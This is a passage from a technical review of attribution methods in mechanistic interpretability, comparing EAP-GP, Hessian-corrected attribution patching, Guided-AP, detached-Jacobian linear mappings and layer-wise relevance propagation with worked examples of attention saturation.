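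*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) plots the gradient along EAP-IG's path for one edge in GPT-2 on the recipient task. The values are close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. The two-key example has the same pattern, with 99.5% of the change in the middle three fifths. The paper concludes that these flat regions make the scores inaccurate. They do when there are only a few steps and most of them land there, but they don't make an exact integral inaccurate, because the gradient is near zero where little changes.

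### EAP-GP's adaptive path

EAP-GP replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model. The path starts at the clean activation $y_c$. At each step, EAP-GP computes the squared distance between the model's output at the current point and its output with the corrupted activation $y'_c$, then moves down the gradient of that distance. It divides the gradient by its norm, so every step has length 1. After $k$ steps, the score is the average gradient of the loss along the path multiplied by the difference $y_c - y'_c$.

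This score doesn't satisfy completeness. A path integral has to multiply each gradient by the step taken there, and the steps of a curved path don't all point along the straight line or cover equal parts of it. Avoiding flat regions can make the error worse, because the average slope rises while the factor multiplying it stays the same. In the two-key example, five points spread evenly between gaps of 3 and −3 would have an average slope of 0.128, and multiplying by −20 would give −2.55.

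EAP-GP's published rule also doesn't guarantee that the path reaches the corrupted activation, because five steps of length 1 can't get further than 5 from the start. When the rule is applied to the query in the two-key example, the steps visit gaps of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the score is −0.04, compared with −0.86 for EAP-IG's five steps. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EAP-GP because the query in this example is a single number, so the path can't go around the flat region, while an activation in GPT-2 Small has hundreds of components. The problem with step length remains in any number of dimensions.

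Still, EAP-GP found more faithful circuits than EAP-IG in 34 of the 42 combinations of task and circuit size that Zhang and colleagues published for GPT-2 Small. They used the same six tasks and gave both methods five steps. The headline gain of 17.7 percentage points comes from the recipient task with 97.5% of the edges removed, where faithfulness rose from 62.4% to 80.1%. At the six other sizes for that task, the difference ranged from −1.5 to 10.3 points. Subject-verb agreement had larger gains, of up to 22.8 points.

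The results for larger models depend on the task. In GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, EAP-GP gained 3 to 14 points when the model had to name the category a word belongs to. On the recipient task, the difference was between −1.1 and 2.6 points. Small differences are somewhat uncertain because the tables have no error bars, and two of them show different methods doing better on the task of choosing a later year with 97.5% of the edges removed.

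The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison between EAP-GP and EAP-IG at equal compute. EAP-GP took 232.5 seconds on the recipient task, nearly five times as long as EAP-IG, although *CircuitKIT* lists it as needing only about twice as much compute for the same number of steps. EAP-IG could have used more than 20 steps in the time EAP-GP took. The extra steps might not have helped much, since Hanna and colleagues found that a few were enough for good circuits. But without that test, we can't tell whether the adaptive path or the additional compute explains the gains. EAP-GP's own faithfulness sometimes fell with more than five steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to oscillation near the corrupted activation, which steps that always have length 1 would cause.

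### How stable the results are

An estimate that is good for one pair of prompts may not hold for the next. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of every edge in GPT-2 Small on the recipient task. These effects varied a lot between prompts, so some of the instability comes from the model and not from gradients. The approximations added more instability. Resampling the data and changing the search settings, including the choice among four gradient estimators, produced very different circuits, and no method was consistently more stable than the others.

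One of the four estimators averages the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs only. This can help when the softmax saturates on only one of the two inputs. In the two-key example, where the softmax is flat at both inputs, it gives −0.0009, the same as attribution patching.

Wu and colleagues tested how much of the variation comes from EAP-IG's weighting of the steps. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit for each set, and measured the circuits' overlap as the share of their combined edges that they had in common. In two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. The theorem about sums may explain this, but the experiment doesn't show whether saturated heads were involved.

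Rewording the prompts had a much greater effect. On subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 Small's circuits fell into two groups depending on the sentence template, and the groups shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. A better path can't remove that variation, and averaging scores over templates mixes edges from separate circuits.

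## Second-order and measured corrections

Two other approaches try to correct the error in the attribution patching estimate without integrating along a path. One uses the curvature at the clean input, and the other measures a few true effects and extrapolates from them.

### The Hessian error term

Attribution patching drops every term of the Taylor expansion after the first. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang restore the next one. Let $\delta = u' - u$ be the change in a component's activation, and let $H$ be the Hessian of $F$ at the clean activation, the matrix of second derivatives $H_{ij} = \partial^2 F/\partial w_i\,\partial w_j$. The error of attribution patching is then

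$$F(u') - F(u) - \delta^{\top}\nabla F(u) = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi, \qquad |\Phi| \le \tfrac{L}{6}\lVert\delta\rVert^3.$$

The quadratic form $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ measures how quickly the slope changes as the activation starts to move towards its corrupted value. The remainder $\Phi$ contains everything else, and $L$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes along that path.

A residual stream vector in GPT-2 Small has 768 components, so the Hessian has 589,824 entries. The correction needs only the product $H\delta$, which we can compute without building the matrix. One backward pass gives the gradient $\nabla F$. Its dot product with the fixed vector $\delta$ is a single number, and a second backward pass differentiates that number to give $H\delta$. The correction is half the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$.

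Zhang and Wang also use the correction as a warning. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat I|}.$$

When the remainder is small, $\tilde R$ is close to the relative error of the estimate. They suggest flagging components that score above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3.

For large patches, they divide the path from $u$ to $u'$ into $K$ equal sub-steps, compute a new gradient and Hessian-vector product at the start of each, and add up the $K$ second-order estimates. Once the sub-steps are small enough, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

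### Curvature at a saturated softmax

The second derivative of the sigmoid is $a_1a_2(a_2-a_1)$. At a score gap of 10, this is −0.0000454, nearly the same magnitude as the slope. In the two-key example, the second-order correction is $\tfrac12 \times 400 \times (-0.0000454) = -0.0091$, which changes the estimate from −0.0009 to −0.010, while the true effect is −0.9999.

The single correction fails here, but the diagnostic correctly flags the estimate as untrustworthy, with a reliability score of 10, far above the threshold. The score doesn't indicate the size of the actual error, which is about 1,100 times the estimate.

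The same limit applies with many tokens. If everything after the softmax is linear and a patched query changes the scores by $c_j$, the correction is

$$\tfrac12\sum_j a_j\,(g_j-\bar g)(c_j-\bar c)^2.$$

With a top weight of $1-\varepsilon$, the correction has size at most $\tfrac12\varepsilon R_c^2R_g$. The bound for attribution patching was $\varepsilon R_cR_g$, so the correction can be larger by a factor of $R_c/2$, but it still shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

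The second-order correction helps more when attention is only moderately concentrated. With two keys, lowering the top weight from 0.95 to 0.5 has a true effect of −0.45, and the correction improves the estimate from −0.14 to −0.33. If the top weight starts at 0.999, the true effect is −0.50, but the correction only improves the estimate from −0.007 to −0.031.

Adding more Taylor terms doesn't solve the problem. In the two-key example, the third-order estimate is −0.07, the fourth-order −0.37 and the fifth-order −1.58. The sigmoid's Taylor series around a gap of 10 converges only for changes smaller than about 10.5, and this patch changes the gap by 20.

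Five sub-steps do much better, giving −0.86. They start at gaps of 10, 6, 2, −2 and −6, so some fall near the steep part of the curve. The curvature terms contribute only −0.0004 to this result, because they are negative at positive gaps and positive at negative ones, and nearly cancel. Integrated gradients with the same five points also give −0.86.

The curvature terms matter when the patch stops halfway. For a patch from 10 to 0, they improve the five-point estimate from −0.25 to −0.45, compared with a true effect of −0.50. Evaluating the gradient at five midpoints instead gives −0.50 without second derivatives.

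The reliability score can also mislead for the two-key head, where it equals half the change in the score gap multiplied by $|a_1-a_2|$. When the head is saturated, $|a_1-a_2|$ is close to 1, so the reliability score depends almost entirely on the size of the patch. Widening the gap from 10 to 15 gives a reliability score of 2.5, although the effect is negligible. At a gap of 0 the curvature is zero, so the reliability score is zero for any patch, even one from 0 to 10, whose effect attribution patching overestimates by a factor of five.

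### Results for heads and neurons

Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. As before, the errors are averages for the five components with the largest true effects. These are some of the results for attention heads:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five sub-steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
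| GPT-2, who receives an object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, who receives an object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, who receives an object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| GPT-2, comparing numbers | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

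A single correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. The exception was Pythia-410M on the recipient task, where the correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches there are too large for a Taylor expansion. A third-order expansion also failed.

A sigmoid can produce the same kind of failure. If a patch moves the score gap from 2 to −10, the true effect on the sigmoid's output is −0.88 and attribution patching estimates −1.26. Adding the second-order term changes the estimate to −7.02, because the curvature at a gap of 2 is large and the term extrapolates it over a distance of 12. This example doesn't show that a softmax caused the failure in Pythia.

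The correction can raise the rank of a component that attribution patching ranked too low. For the GPT-2 head whose effect attribution patching underestimated by a factor of 4.4, the correction raised the estimate from 0.17 to 0.40, compared with a true effect of 0.77. This moved the head from 27th place to 12th, inside the top 20. The overall ranking of the 144 heads barely changed.

Zhang and Wang integrated along a separate path for each head, so the error of integrated gradients should approach zero as points are added. But on the recipient task with Pythia-410M, it rose slightly, from 17.3% with 10 points to 18.5% with 35. On fact recall with Gemma-2-2B, two methods that should both converge to the true value agree to within 0.1 percentage points, but both are off by about 40%. Much of the remaining error probably comes from something other than curvature, such as a mismatch between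 what the estimates and the reference runs measure.

In a sample of heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, a reliability threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, but only 36% of those had errors that large.

Flagging components saves compute only when it is used to choose where to apply a more compute-intensive method, such as several sub-steps or an exact patch. Zhang and Wang propose computing corrections only for flagged components to save compute, but the score already includes the correction, so computing the score for every component also gives every single-step correction.

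### Cost compared with integrated gradients

Five sub-steps and ten-point integrated gradients did not differ significantly on seven of nine combinations when both used ten backward passes per head. The sub-steps were significantly better on the other two, by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points.

Zhang and Wang didn't run integrated gradients on models with 8 billion or more parameters because they estimated it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points for each head requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Their single correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours.

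This makes the correction seem to need little compute, but the more relevant comparison is with activation patching itself. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang ran exact patches on Qwen3-8B in batches, at about 0.009 seconds each. At that rate, patching 1,024 heads on 50 prompts would take under eight minutes. That is thousands of times less than 25 GPU-days, though the comparison is rough because the two papers used different models and GPUs. EAP-IG also remains practical for large models.

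Computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each component is slower than patching each component exactly, as is computing a separate integral. In the same measurements on Qwen3-8B, one product took about as long as 15 exact patches.

The correction becomes cheap only if one product serves all the components. Zhang and Wang describe such a shortcut, in which they compute a single product for all the activation changes together and read off each component's part. For component $i$, this gives

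$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^{\top}\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

where $H_{ij}$ now stands for the block of second derivatives that links components $i$ and $j$. Patching component $i$ alone requires only the term with $j = i$. Suppose the metric is the product of two activations that both fall from 1 to 0. Patching either one has an effect of −1, which attribution patching estimates exactly. The joint product adds 0.5 to each estimate, so each becomes −0.5. Together they equal the effect of patching both activations, but each is wrong for its own patch.

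In a large model, these cross terms can dominate. Across the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on the recipient task, Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that the median ratio of the combined size of a head's cross terms (the square root of their summed squares) to the head's own curvature was 77. Zhang and Wang's accuracy figures assume two backward passes per head, which suggests that they computed separate products for them, so those figures don't establish how accurate the shortcut is.

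### Whether the error arises downstream

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of attribution patching's error comes from nonlinearities in later layers, not from curvature at the patched component. If that were true of queries and keys, the query-key fix would correct the wrong part of the network.

Their experiments on individual components patched neurons, MLP outputs, residual stream vectors and sparse autoencoder features. For attention heads, they patched the weighted sum of values before the output matrix, but not queries or keys. Only the circuit tests include queries and keys, with separate incoming edges for each head's query, key and value. Using five sub-steps did better than EAP-IG on both benchmark scores in five of six settings, but those scores don't show how accurate the estimates for queries and keys were.

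For head outputs, the conclusion follows from the choice of component, because the weighted sum of values reaches the residual stream through a single matrix. The patched component therefore introduces no nonlinearity, and all the error must arise later.

The neuron results contradict it. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when Zhang and Wang patched a neuron before its activation function and 4.3% when they patched it afterwards. In Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35.4% and 6.2%. Overwriting a neuron's input with its corrupted value has the same effect as overwriting its output with the corrupted output. The estimates differ only in whether they linearize the activation function, so that linearization must account for most of the larger error, unless differences between the samples explain it. In Pythia-410M, adding the second-order correction when patching before the activation function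 left an error of 11.7%, still higher than the 4.3% from patching after it.

The nonlinearity next to a query or key is the softmax. Kramár and colleagues removed many false negatives by recomputing the softmax and linearizing only the later layers, which is direct evidence of large local errors. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their main comparison because AtP\* works at a different granularity. Their second-order correction did better than their own version of AtP\* on heads in Pythia-410M, with an error of 1.0%, but that test didn't include queries or keys either. Their claim about downstream error therefore holds for head outputs, but they have no evidence that it holds for saturated queries and keys.

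### Learning the error from a few exact patches

Zhang and Wang published their next method, Guided-AP, with Minxing Zheng in October 2026. It measures the true effects of a few components and uses the errors it finds to adjust the other estimates, so the correction doesn't use derivatives.

On a single prompt, Guided-AP uses 256 exact patches for one layer, which has 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B. It ranks the neurons by estimated effect, divides the ranking into eight equal groups, and patches a sample of 64 neurons, eight from each group. It then subtracts each sampled neuron's estimated effect from its true effect and takes the median difference. It uses the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates, and adds the median difference to the estimate for every unpatched neuron.

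A single adjustment can help because the errors often have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors shared a sign in 43% to 51% of prompt and layer combinations, depending on the task. But the sample has to be representative. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the adjustment increased the error in eight of nine settings.

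They compared Guided-AP with spending the same time on patching more of the top candidates. Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% lower in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B, where it patched only 1% of the neurons in a layer. For Gemma-2-9B, they also measured the other methods on a smaller set of prompts. On the recipient task, the results were:

| Method | Error relative to total effects | Seconds per layer |
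|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| Patching more top candidates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One second-order correction | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five sub-steps | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points | 1.31% | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125 |

Each derivative method corrected only 256 neurons, which limited how much it could reduce the total error. Even so, correcting those 256 with five sub-steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly.

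Guided-AP's advantage depends on the accuracy required. Patching the top candidates took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP to get the average error on the recipient task below 1%. On subject-verb agreement, 32 exact patches reached that target in a third of Guided-AP's time. On fact recall, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

Lower average error doesn't help much with false negatives, because adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate can't single out one neuron whose error is much larger than the rest. Any particular neuron in the layer has only about a 0.4% chance of being in the sample of 64. Both Guided-AP and ordinary verification already found nearly all of the ten largest effects in these tests, so the tests contained few serious false negatives.

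A second version learns a separate correction for each component from several prompts of the same task. Zhang, Zheng and Wang tested it on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, averaged the errors for each head, and added that average to the head's mean estimate on 100 other prompts. For a head with a true average error $\bar e$, a correction $\bar c$ helps only if it has the same sign as $\bar e$ and is less than twice as large.

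On fact recall, the correction lowered the error of the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%, although only 13% to 18% of the heads were measured. On the recipient task with Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. The paper attributes this to selection bias, because a head was measured only on prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors there may be unusual. The method also requires initial work that is only worthwhile in a long analysis. Where it helped, it broke even after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. With only 100 prompts, patching more components directly was always better.

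In principle, this version could learn the recurring error of a consistently saturated head. But the 1,600 measurements cover only the 32 heads with the largest estimates on each of the 50 prompts. If saturation keeps a head's estimate near zero on every prompt, the method never measures that head and can't learn its error.

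## Rewriting a whole model as a linear map with the detached Jacobian

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) holds a model's nonlinear parts constant at the values they take on one prompt, whereas path integrals and second derivatives are meant to capture how those parts change with an activation. With those parts fixed, the rest of the computation is linear, so a set of matrices, one for each input token, maps the prompt's embeddings to the vector from which the model predicts the next token.

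Golden rewrites a whole model as a linear map by detaching certain computed quantities, which means treating them as constants in the backward pass. The model's output stays the same, but the derivative loses every contribution that passes through a detached quantity.

### The construction

In many recent language models, we can write each operation as $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input. Golden detaches $A(x)$ and differentiates only through the second factor:

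| Operation | Formula | Detached factor |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | $x/r(x)$ | the scale $r(x)$ |
| Swish activation function | $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\beta x)$ | the sigmoid |
| Gated MLP layer | $W_D\big(\text{gate}(x)\odot W_U x\big)$ | the gate |
| Attention head | $W_O\sum_j a_{ij}W_V x_j$ | the attention weights |

The scale $r(x)$ measures the size of the vector, and $\beta$ is a fixed number. A gated MLP layer multiplies two functions of its input component by component (written $\odot$). One function is linear, and the other, the gate, contains an activation function.

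With these factors constant, each layer multiplies the residual stream vectors of all tokens, stacked into one long vector $x$, by a fixed matrix $A_\ell$. The output of $L$ layers is then $A_L\cdots A_1x$. The chain rule multiplies the same matrices in the same order, so the derivative of the output with respect to the embeddings is the product $A_L\cdots A_1$. Cutting it into one block per input token gives

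$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}\,x_i,$$

where $y$ is the output vector and $x_i$ is now the embedding of token $i$. The blocks $J_i^+$ make up the detached Jacobian. In Llama 3.2 3B, an embedding has 3,072 components, so each block has 3,072 rows and as many columns.

The construction requires linear layers without bias terms. Differentiation removes biases, so the sum would omit their contribution to the output. GPT-2 has biases, so reconstructing its output exactly would require an extra term. Biases in the queries and keys don't cause this error, because they affect the output only through the detached attention weights.

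### Why the ordinary Jacobian doesn't return the output

If we ignore normalization, the detached derivative of a single head's output $h_i$ with respect to $x_j$ is $a_{ij}W_OW_V$. Multiplying this by $x_j$ and summing over the tokens $j$ gives $h_i$, because the sum is the head's formula.

The ordinary derivative also includes the score path. To see what this adds, multiply all the embeddings by a number $t$. The ordinary Jacobian times the embeddings equals the rate at which the output changes with $t$ at $t=1$. The values grow in proportion to $t$, but the scores grow with $t^2$, because the queries and the keys both grow. Therefore

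$$\sum_j \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}\,x_j = h_i + 2\,W_O\sum_j a_{ij}(z_{ij}-\bar z_i)\,v_j, \qquad \bar z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}z_{ij}.$$

For the head with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and values of 1, 3 and 0, the extra term is −0.279, so the ordinary Jacobian gives 1.12, while the detached one gives the true output, 1.399.

A gated layer has the same problem. Suppose it computes $\text{Swish}(x_1)\cdot x_2$ with $\beta = 1$, and the input is $(2, 3)$. The gate is $2 \times \text{sigmoid}(2) = 1.762$, and the output is 5.285. If we detach the gate, the derivative is $(0,\ 1.762)$, and multiplying it by the input gives the output, 5.285. The ordinary derivative is $(3.272,\ 1.762)$, and multiplying it by the input gives 11.83.

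Normalization is the most extreme case. Doubling a vector doesn't change its normalized version, so the ordinary Jacobian of normalization times the input is zero.

Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input does give the output if scaling the input by any positive $t$ also scales the output by $t$. ReLU networks have this property when their layers add no constants. A ReLU passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Golden adapted the idea from research on image-denoising networks of this kind.

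### Reconstruction tests

Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, and gave further examples from DeepSeek, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. With 64-bit arithmetic, the detached Jacobian reproduced the output vector with a relative error (the length of the error divided by the length of the output) below $10^{-13}$ in models as large as Qwen 3 14B. The ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was not close to the output.

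The paper's first version described language models as "locally linear mappings" in its title and reported errors of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit precision, in models up to Llama 3.3 70B. The latest version lists Qwen 3 14B as the largest model for the reconstruction, although an appendix still includes singular values for models with up to 70 billion parameters. The new title uses "equivalent" instead of "locally linear", which is more accurate because the map doesn't hold in any neighbourhood of the prompt.

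The errors shrink with more precise arithmetic, as we would expect from rounding. The reconstruction follows from algebra for any weights, including those of an untrained model, so these tests check the implementation but aren't evidence about what a trained model has learned.

Computing the full matrices took about 10 seconds for an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B. For longer prompts, Golden used an approximate method that finds only the largest singular values and their vectors. It found the top 16 for prompts of up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B, and only the largest for each token in prompts of more than 400.

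### Singular vectors and "The bridge out of Marin is the"

Golden's claims about how models work rest mainly on the singular value decompositions of these matrices. Each right singular vector is a direction in the space of input embeddings, and the matching left singular vector is the output direction that the matrix turns it into. With $\sigma_i$ for the singular values, the stable rank,

$$R = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\max}^2},$$

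is close to 1 if one singular value is much larger than all the others. Over 100 short phrases, the matrices for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. For later tokens, it was higher in Qwen than in Llama.

Golden concludes from spectra like these that a few singular vectors are enough to approximate the entire forward computation. A low stable rank alone can't establish this, because the output also depends on the embedding that the matrix multiplies. For example, a matrix with singular values of 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01. If the embedding's components along the two corresponding right singular vectors are 0.05 and 1, the first direction contributes 0.5 to the output and the second contributes 1.

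Golden interprets the left singular vectors by converting them into words with the model's output matrix, and the right ones by finding the closest token embeddings. His main example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". Llama 3.2 3B continues it with "most", and the left singular vectors decode to "most", "first" and other plausible continuations. The right singular vectors decode to variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words that have no clear connection to the prompt.

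Golden also computes the matrices for the output of each layer. In Qwen 3, which continues the prompt with "only", the decoded words make no sense in early layers. By layer 25, they include "bridge", "exit" and "highway", and "only" becomes prominent later. The latest version of the paper attributes these words to Qwen 3 14B, but an earlier version attributes them to Qwen 3 8B, so it isn't clear which model produced them.

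The weaker singular vectors are sometimes more informative. For 38 of the 100 phrases, Qwen's weaker vectors contained related words from other languages. For "The broken", these words included the Chinese for bicycle, vase, necklace and window.

In a pilot experiment, Golden used the detached Jacobian matrices to steer models. He computed them at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplied them by the embeddings of a different prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's activation. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Given a prompt about visiting New York, Gemma 3 12B generated text about a nonexistent Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

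Golden considers this validation that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic representations. However, the experiment applies the matrices to a prompt for which they aren't exact. If they are also close to rank one at that layer, they send almost any embedding in nearly the same direction, and the method may do little more than add a fixed vector, which researchers already do to steer models. The pilot uses one prompt for each of three models and doesn't compare the method with that simpler one, so it doesn't show that the matrices contain anything more than a fixed vector would.

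### Exact at one prompt

Reproducing an output is different from predicting how it changes. The Swish function with an input of 2 illustrates the difference:

| | Output at 2 | Change in output from 2 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.762 | 0.109 |
| Ordinary derivative | 2.182 | 0.109 |
| Detached derivative | 1.762 | 0.088 |

We multiply each derivative by 2 to estimate the output and by 0.1 to estimate the change. The ordinary derivative gets the output wrong but predicts the change almost perfectly. The detached derivative reproduces the output but underestimates the change by 19%, because it ignores how the sigmoid rises with the input. Using a smaller input change doesn't reduce this percentage much.

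Golden acknowledges that the map is exact only at the prompt where he computes it, and that the matrices would be extremely different a short distance away. He argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are sequences of discrete tokens, so there is little need to study embeddings between words. That is reasonable for describing one prompt, but patching compares two, and every scale, gate and attention weight may differ between them. The matrices for the Barcelona prompt therefore don't predict what the model does when we replace activations with those from the Beijing prompt.

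The result is stronger for ReLU networks without bias terms, because each matrix stays the same throughout a region around its input. It therefore gives the exact output and the exact effect of any change to the input that stays within the region. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), which Golden wrote with two colleagues, calls these networks piecewise linear and models with gates or softmax attention "point-wise" linear. In both cases, the analyst replaces the nonlinear model with a large collection of linear ones.

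Those linear models are also ordinary derivatives only in ReLU networks. On simulated genetic data, averaging a ReLU network's Jacobian over the test inputs accurately recovered the effects of individual genetic variants. We can't assume that averaging detached Jacobians would be as accurate, because detached Jacobians leave out part of the model's response to its input.

### Many matrices return the same output

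Linear maps other than the detached Jacobian can also reproduce the output. In the gated layer with an input of $(2, 3)$, we could detach the second factor and the sigmoid inside the gate, and differentiate through the rest of the gate. The derivative is then $(2.642,\ 0)$, and multiplying it by the input also gives 5.285. The detached Jacobian attributes the whole output to $x_2$, while this map attributes all of it to $x_1$. Any weighted average of the two also reproduces the output exactly.

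Attention allows a similar choice. In the two-key example, the head's output is the first token's weight, 0.99995, times its value, 1. Golden's construction holds the weight constant and attributes the output to the value. But the weight also equals 0.099995 times the first token's score, which is the query of 10 times a key of 1. If we hold that factor, the key and the value constant, the derivative with respect to the query is 0.099995. Multiplying it by the query gives 0.99995, which attributes the whole output to the query. This is a poor choice because adding a constant to both scores would change the factor. Still, it reproduces the output exactly, so exactness can't be the reason to attribute a head's output to its values.

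For a whole model, the freedom is enormous. With eight input tokens in Llama 3.2 3B, 24,576 matrix entries determine each component of the output, and the reconstruction imposes only one equation on them. With a single token, the matrix

$$\frac{y\,x^{\top}}{x^{\top}x}$$

sends the embedding $x$ to the output $y$, and we can write it down without knowing anything else about the model. Its stable rank is exactly 1. Its right singular vector points along the embedding and its left one along the output, so they decode to the input token and the model's prediction. An exact reconstruction, a low rank and sensible words for the strongest direction are therefore not enough to show that a matrix describes the model's computation.

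The case for the detached Jacobian is stronger because its factors are the model's own weight matrices, scales, gates and attention weights. Its weaker singular vectors can also contain information that the trivial matrix lacks, such as Qwen's words for breakable objects. But if the stable rank is 1.01, the second singular value is at most a tenth of the first, so these vectors may contribute very little to the output.

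### Constant attention weights at a saturated head

At a saturated head, the derivative through the score path is close to zero, so detaching the attention weights barely changes the derivative of the attention step. In the two-key example, the ordinary Jacobian times the embeddings gives 1.0009, almost the same as the true output of 0.99995. Detaching scales and gates can still change the derivative of the whole model.

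Neither the ordinary derivative nor the detached one predicts the effect of a patch that changes the attention weights. Detaching the weights reduces the derivative of the metric with respect to the score gap $s$ from 0.0000454 to exactly zero. The estimated effect of patching the query therefore goes from −0.0009 to zero, while the true effect is −0.9999.

The same caution applies to a comparison in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper about Anthropic's Claude models. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds words that an activation tends to make a model say, immediately or later. The lens averages, over a thousand prompts, the ordinary derivatives of the residual stream at the end of the model with respect to the residual stream at one layer. Holding the attention patterns constant while computing the derivatives gave qualitatively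 similar results.

This may be because many heads are saturated, or because the score path's contributions have different signs on different prompts and cancel in the average. Both versions of the lens leave out large shifts in attention, so the result doesn't mean that the choice of tokens to attend to is unimportant.

Detaching removes much more at a head that divides its attention evenly between two tokens. In the two-key example, it reduces the derivative at a score gap of zero from 0.25 to zero. The ordinary derivative would at least have shown that the head's attention was sensitive to its query.

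A multiple-choice question from Kamath and colleagues shows what attribution leaves unexplained when attention weights are held constant. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year in which World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B". The attribution graph correctly showed a direct connection from the "B" in the list to the answer, but it didn't explain why the model copied "B" and not "A" or "C". When Kamath and colleagues decomposed the attention scores, they found that the heads responsible attended to features marking a correct answer. To test this, they weakened those features on option B and strengthened them on another option, which changed the answer.

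A detached Jacobian for this prompt would have the same gap. It could show that the embedding of "B" supplied the answer, but the constant attention weights would hide the effect of "1945" on where the heads attend. They would also hide the effect of word order. Models such as Llama 3 encode position by rotating queries and keys, so if two earlier words change places, the final prediction can change only because the attention weights do. The matrices would differ for the new order, but no term in either sum would represent the effect of the order.

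## Relevance propagation with attention weights held constant

Three years before Golden's paper, *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) treated attention weights and normalization scales as constants. It did so to divide a model's output among its input tokens using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

### Relevance and conservation

LRP starts with a number at the model's output, such as the logit of the predicted token, and divides it among the activations one layer below. It then divides each share among the activations below that, until it reaches the input. An activation's share is its relevance. The conservation rule requires the relevances in every layer to add up to the same total:

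$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \sum_j R(y_j),$$

where the $x_i$ are a layer's inputs and the $y_j$ its outputs. This is completeness applied to each layer separately.

In a linear layer with $y_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it adds to the output:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{y_j}\,R(y_j).$$

For example, if $y = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ and the input is $(4, 1)$, the two terms contribute 8 and 3 to an output of 11. If the output has a relevance of 5.5, the inputs receive 4 and 1.5. Implementations add a tiny number to the denominator in case the output is zero.

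Ali and colleagues point out that multiplying activations by their ordinary gradients fits the same scheme, with the derivative $\partial y_j/\partial x_i$ in place of $w_{ji}$. This let them check conservation layer by layer, and they found that ordinary gradients violate it in two places, attention heads and normalization.

### How attention breaks conservation

For the three-token head, the ordinary Jacobian gave 1.12 instead of the true output, 1.399. The values receive the full relevance of 1.399, but the query and the keys each add −0.140. Each extra term equals $r\cdot\mathrm{Cov}_a(z, v)$. Ali and colleagues state this result for scores and inputs that average to zero under the attention weights, but both extra terms in their general equation equal the covariance without that assumption.

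Conservation is violated most when attention is moderately concentrated. With two keys and a score gap of 2, the relevances add up to 1.30 for an output of 0.88. At a gap of 10, the sum almost equals the output, so a conservation check can't detect that the gradient misses the query's influence at a saturated head.

The constant-attention rule removes the covariance term. With fixed weights, the head is a linear layer, and the linear rule applies to each component of the output:

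$$R(v_j) = \frac{a_j v_j}{o}\,R(o).$$

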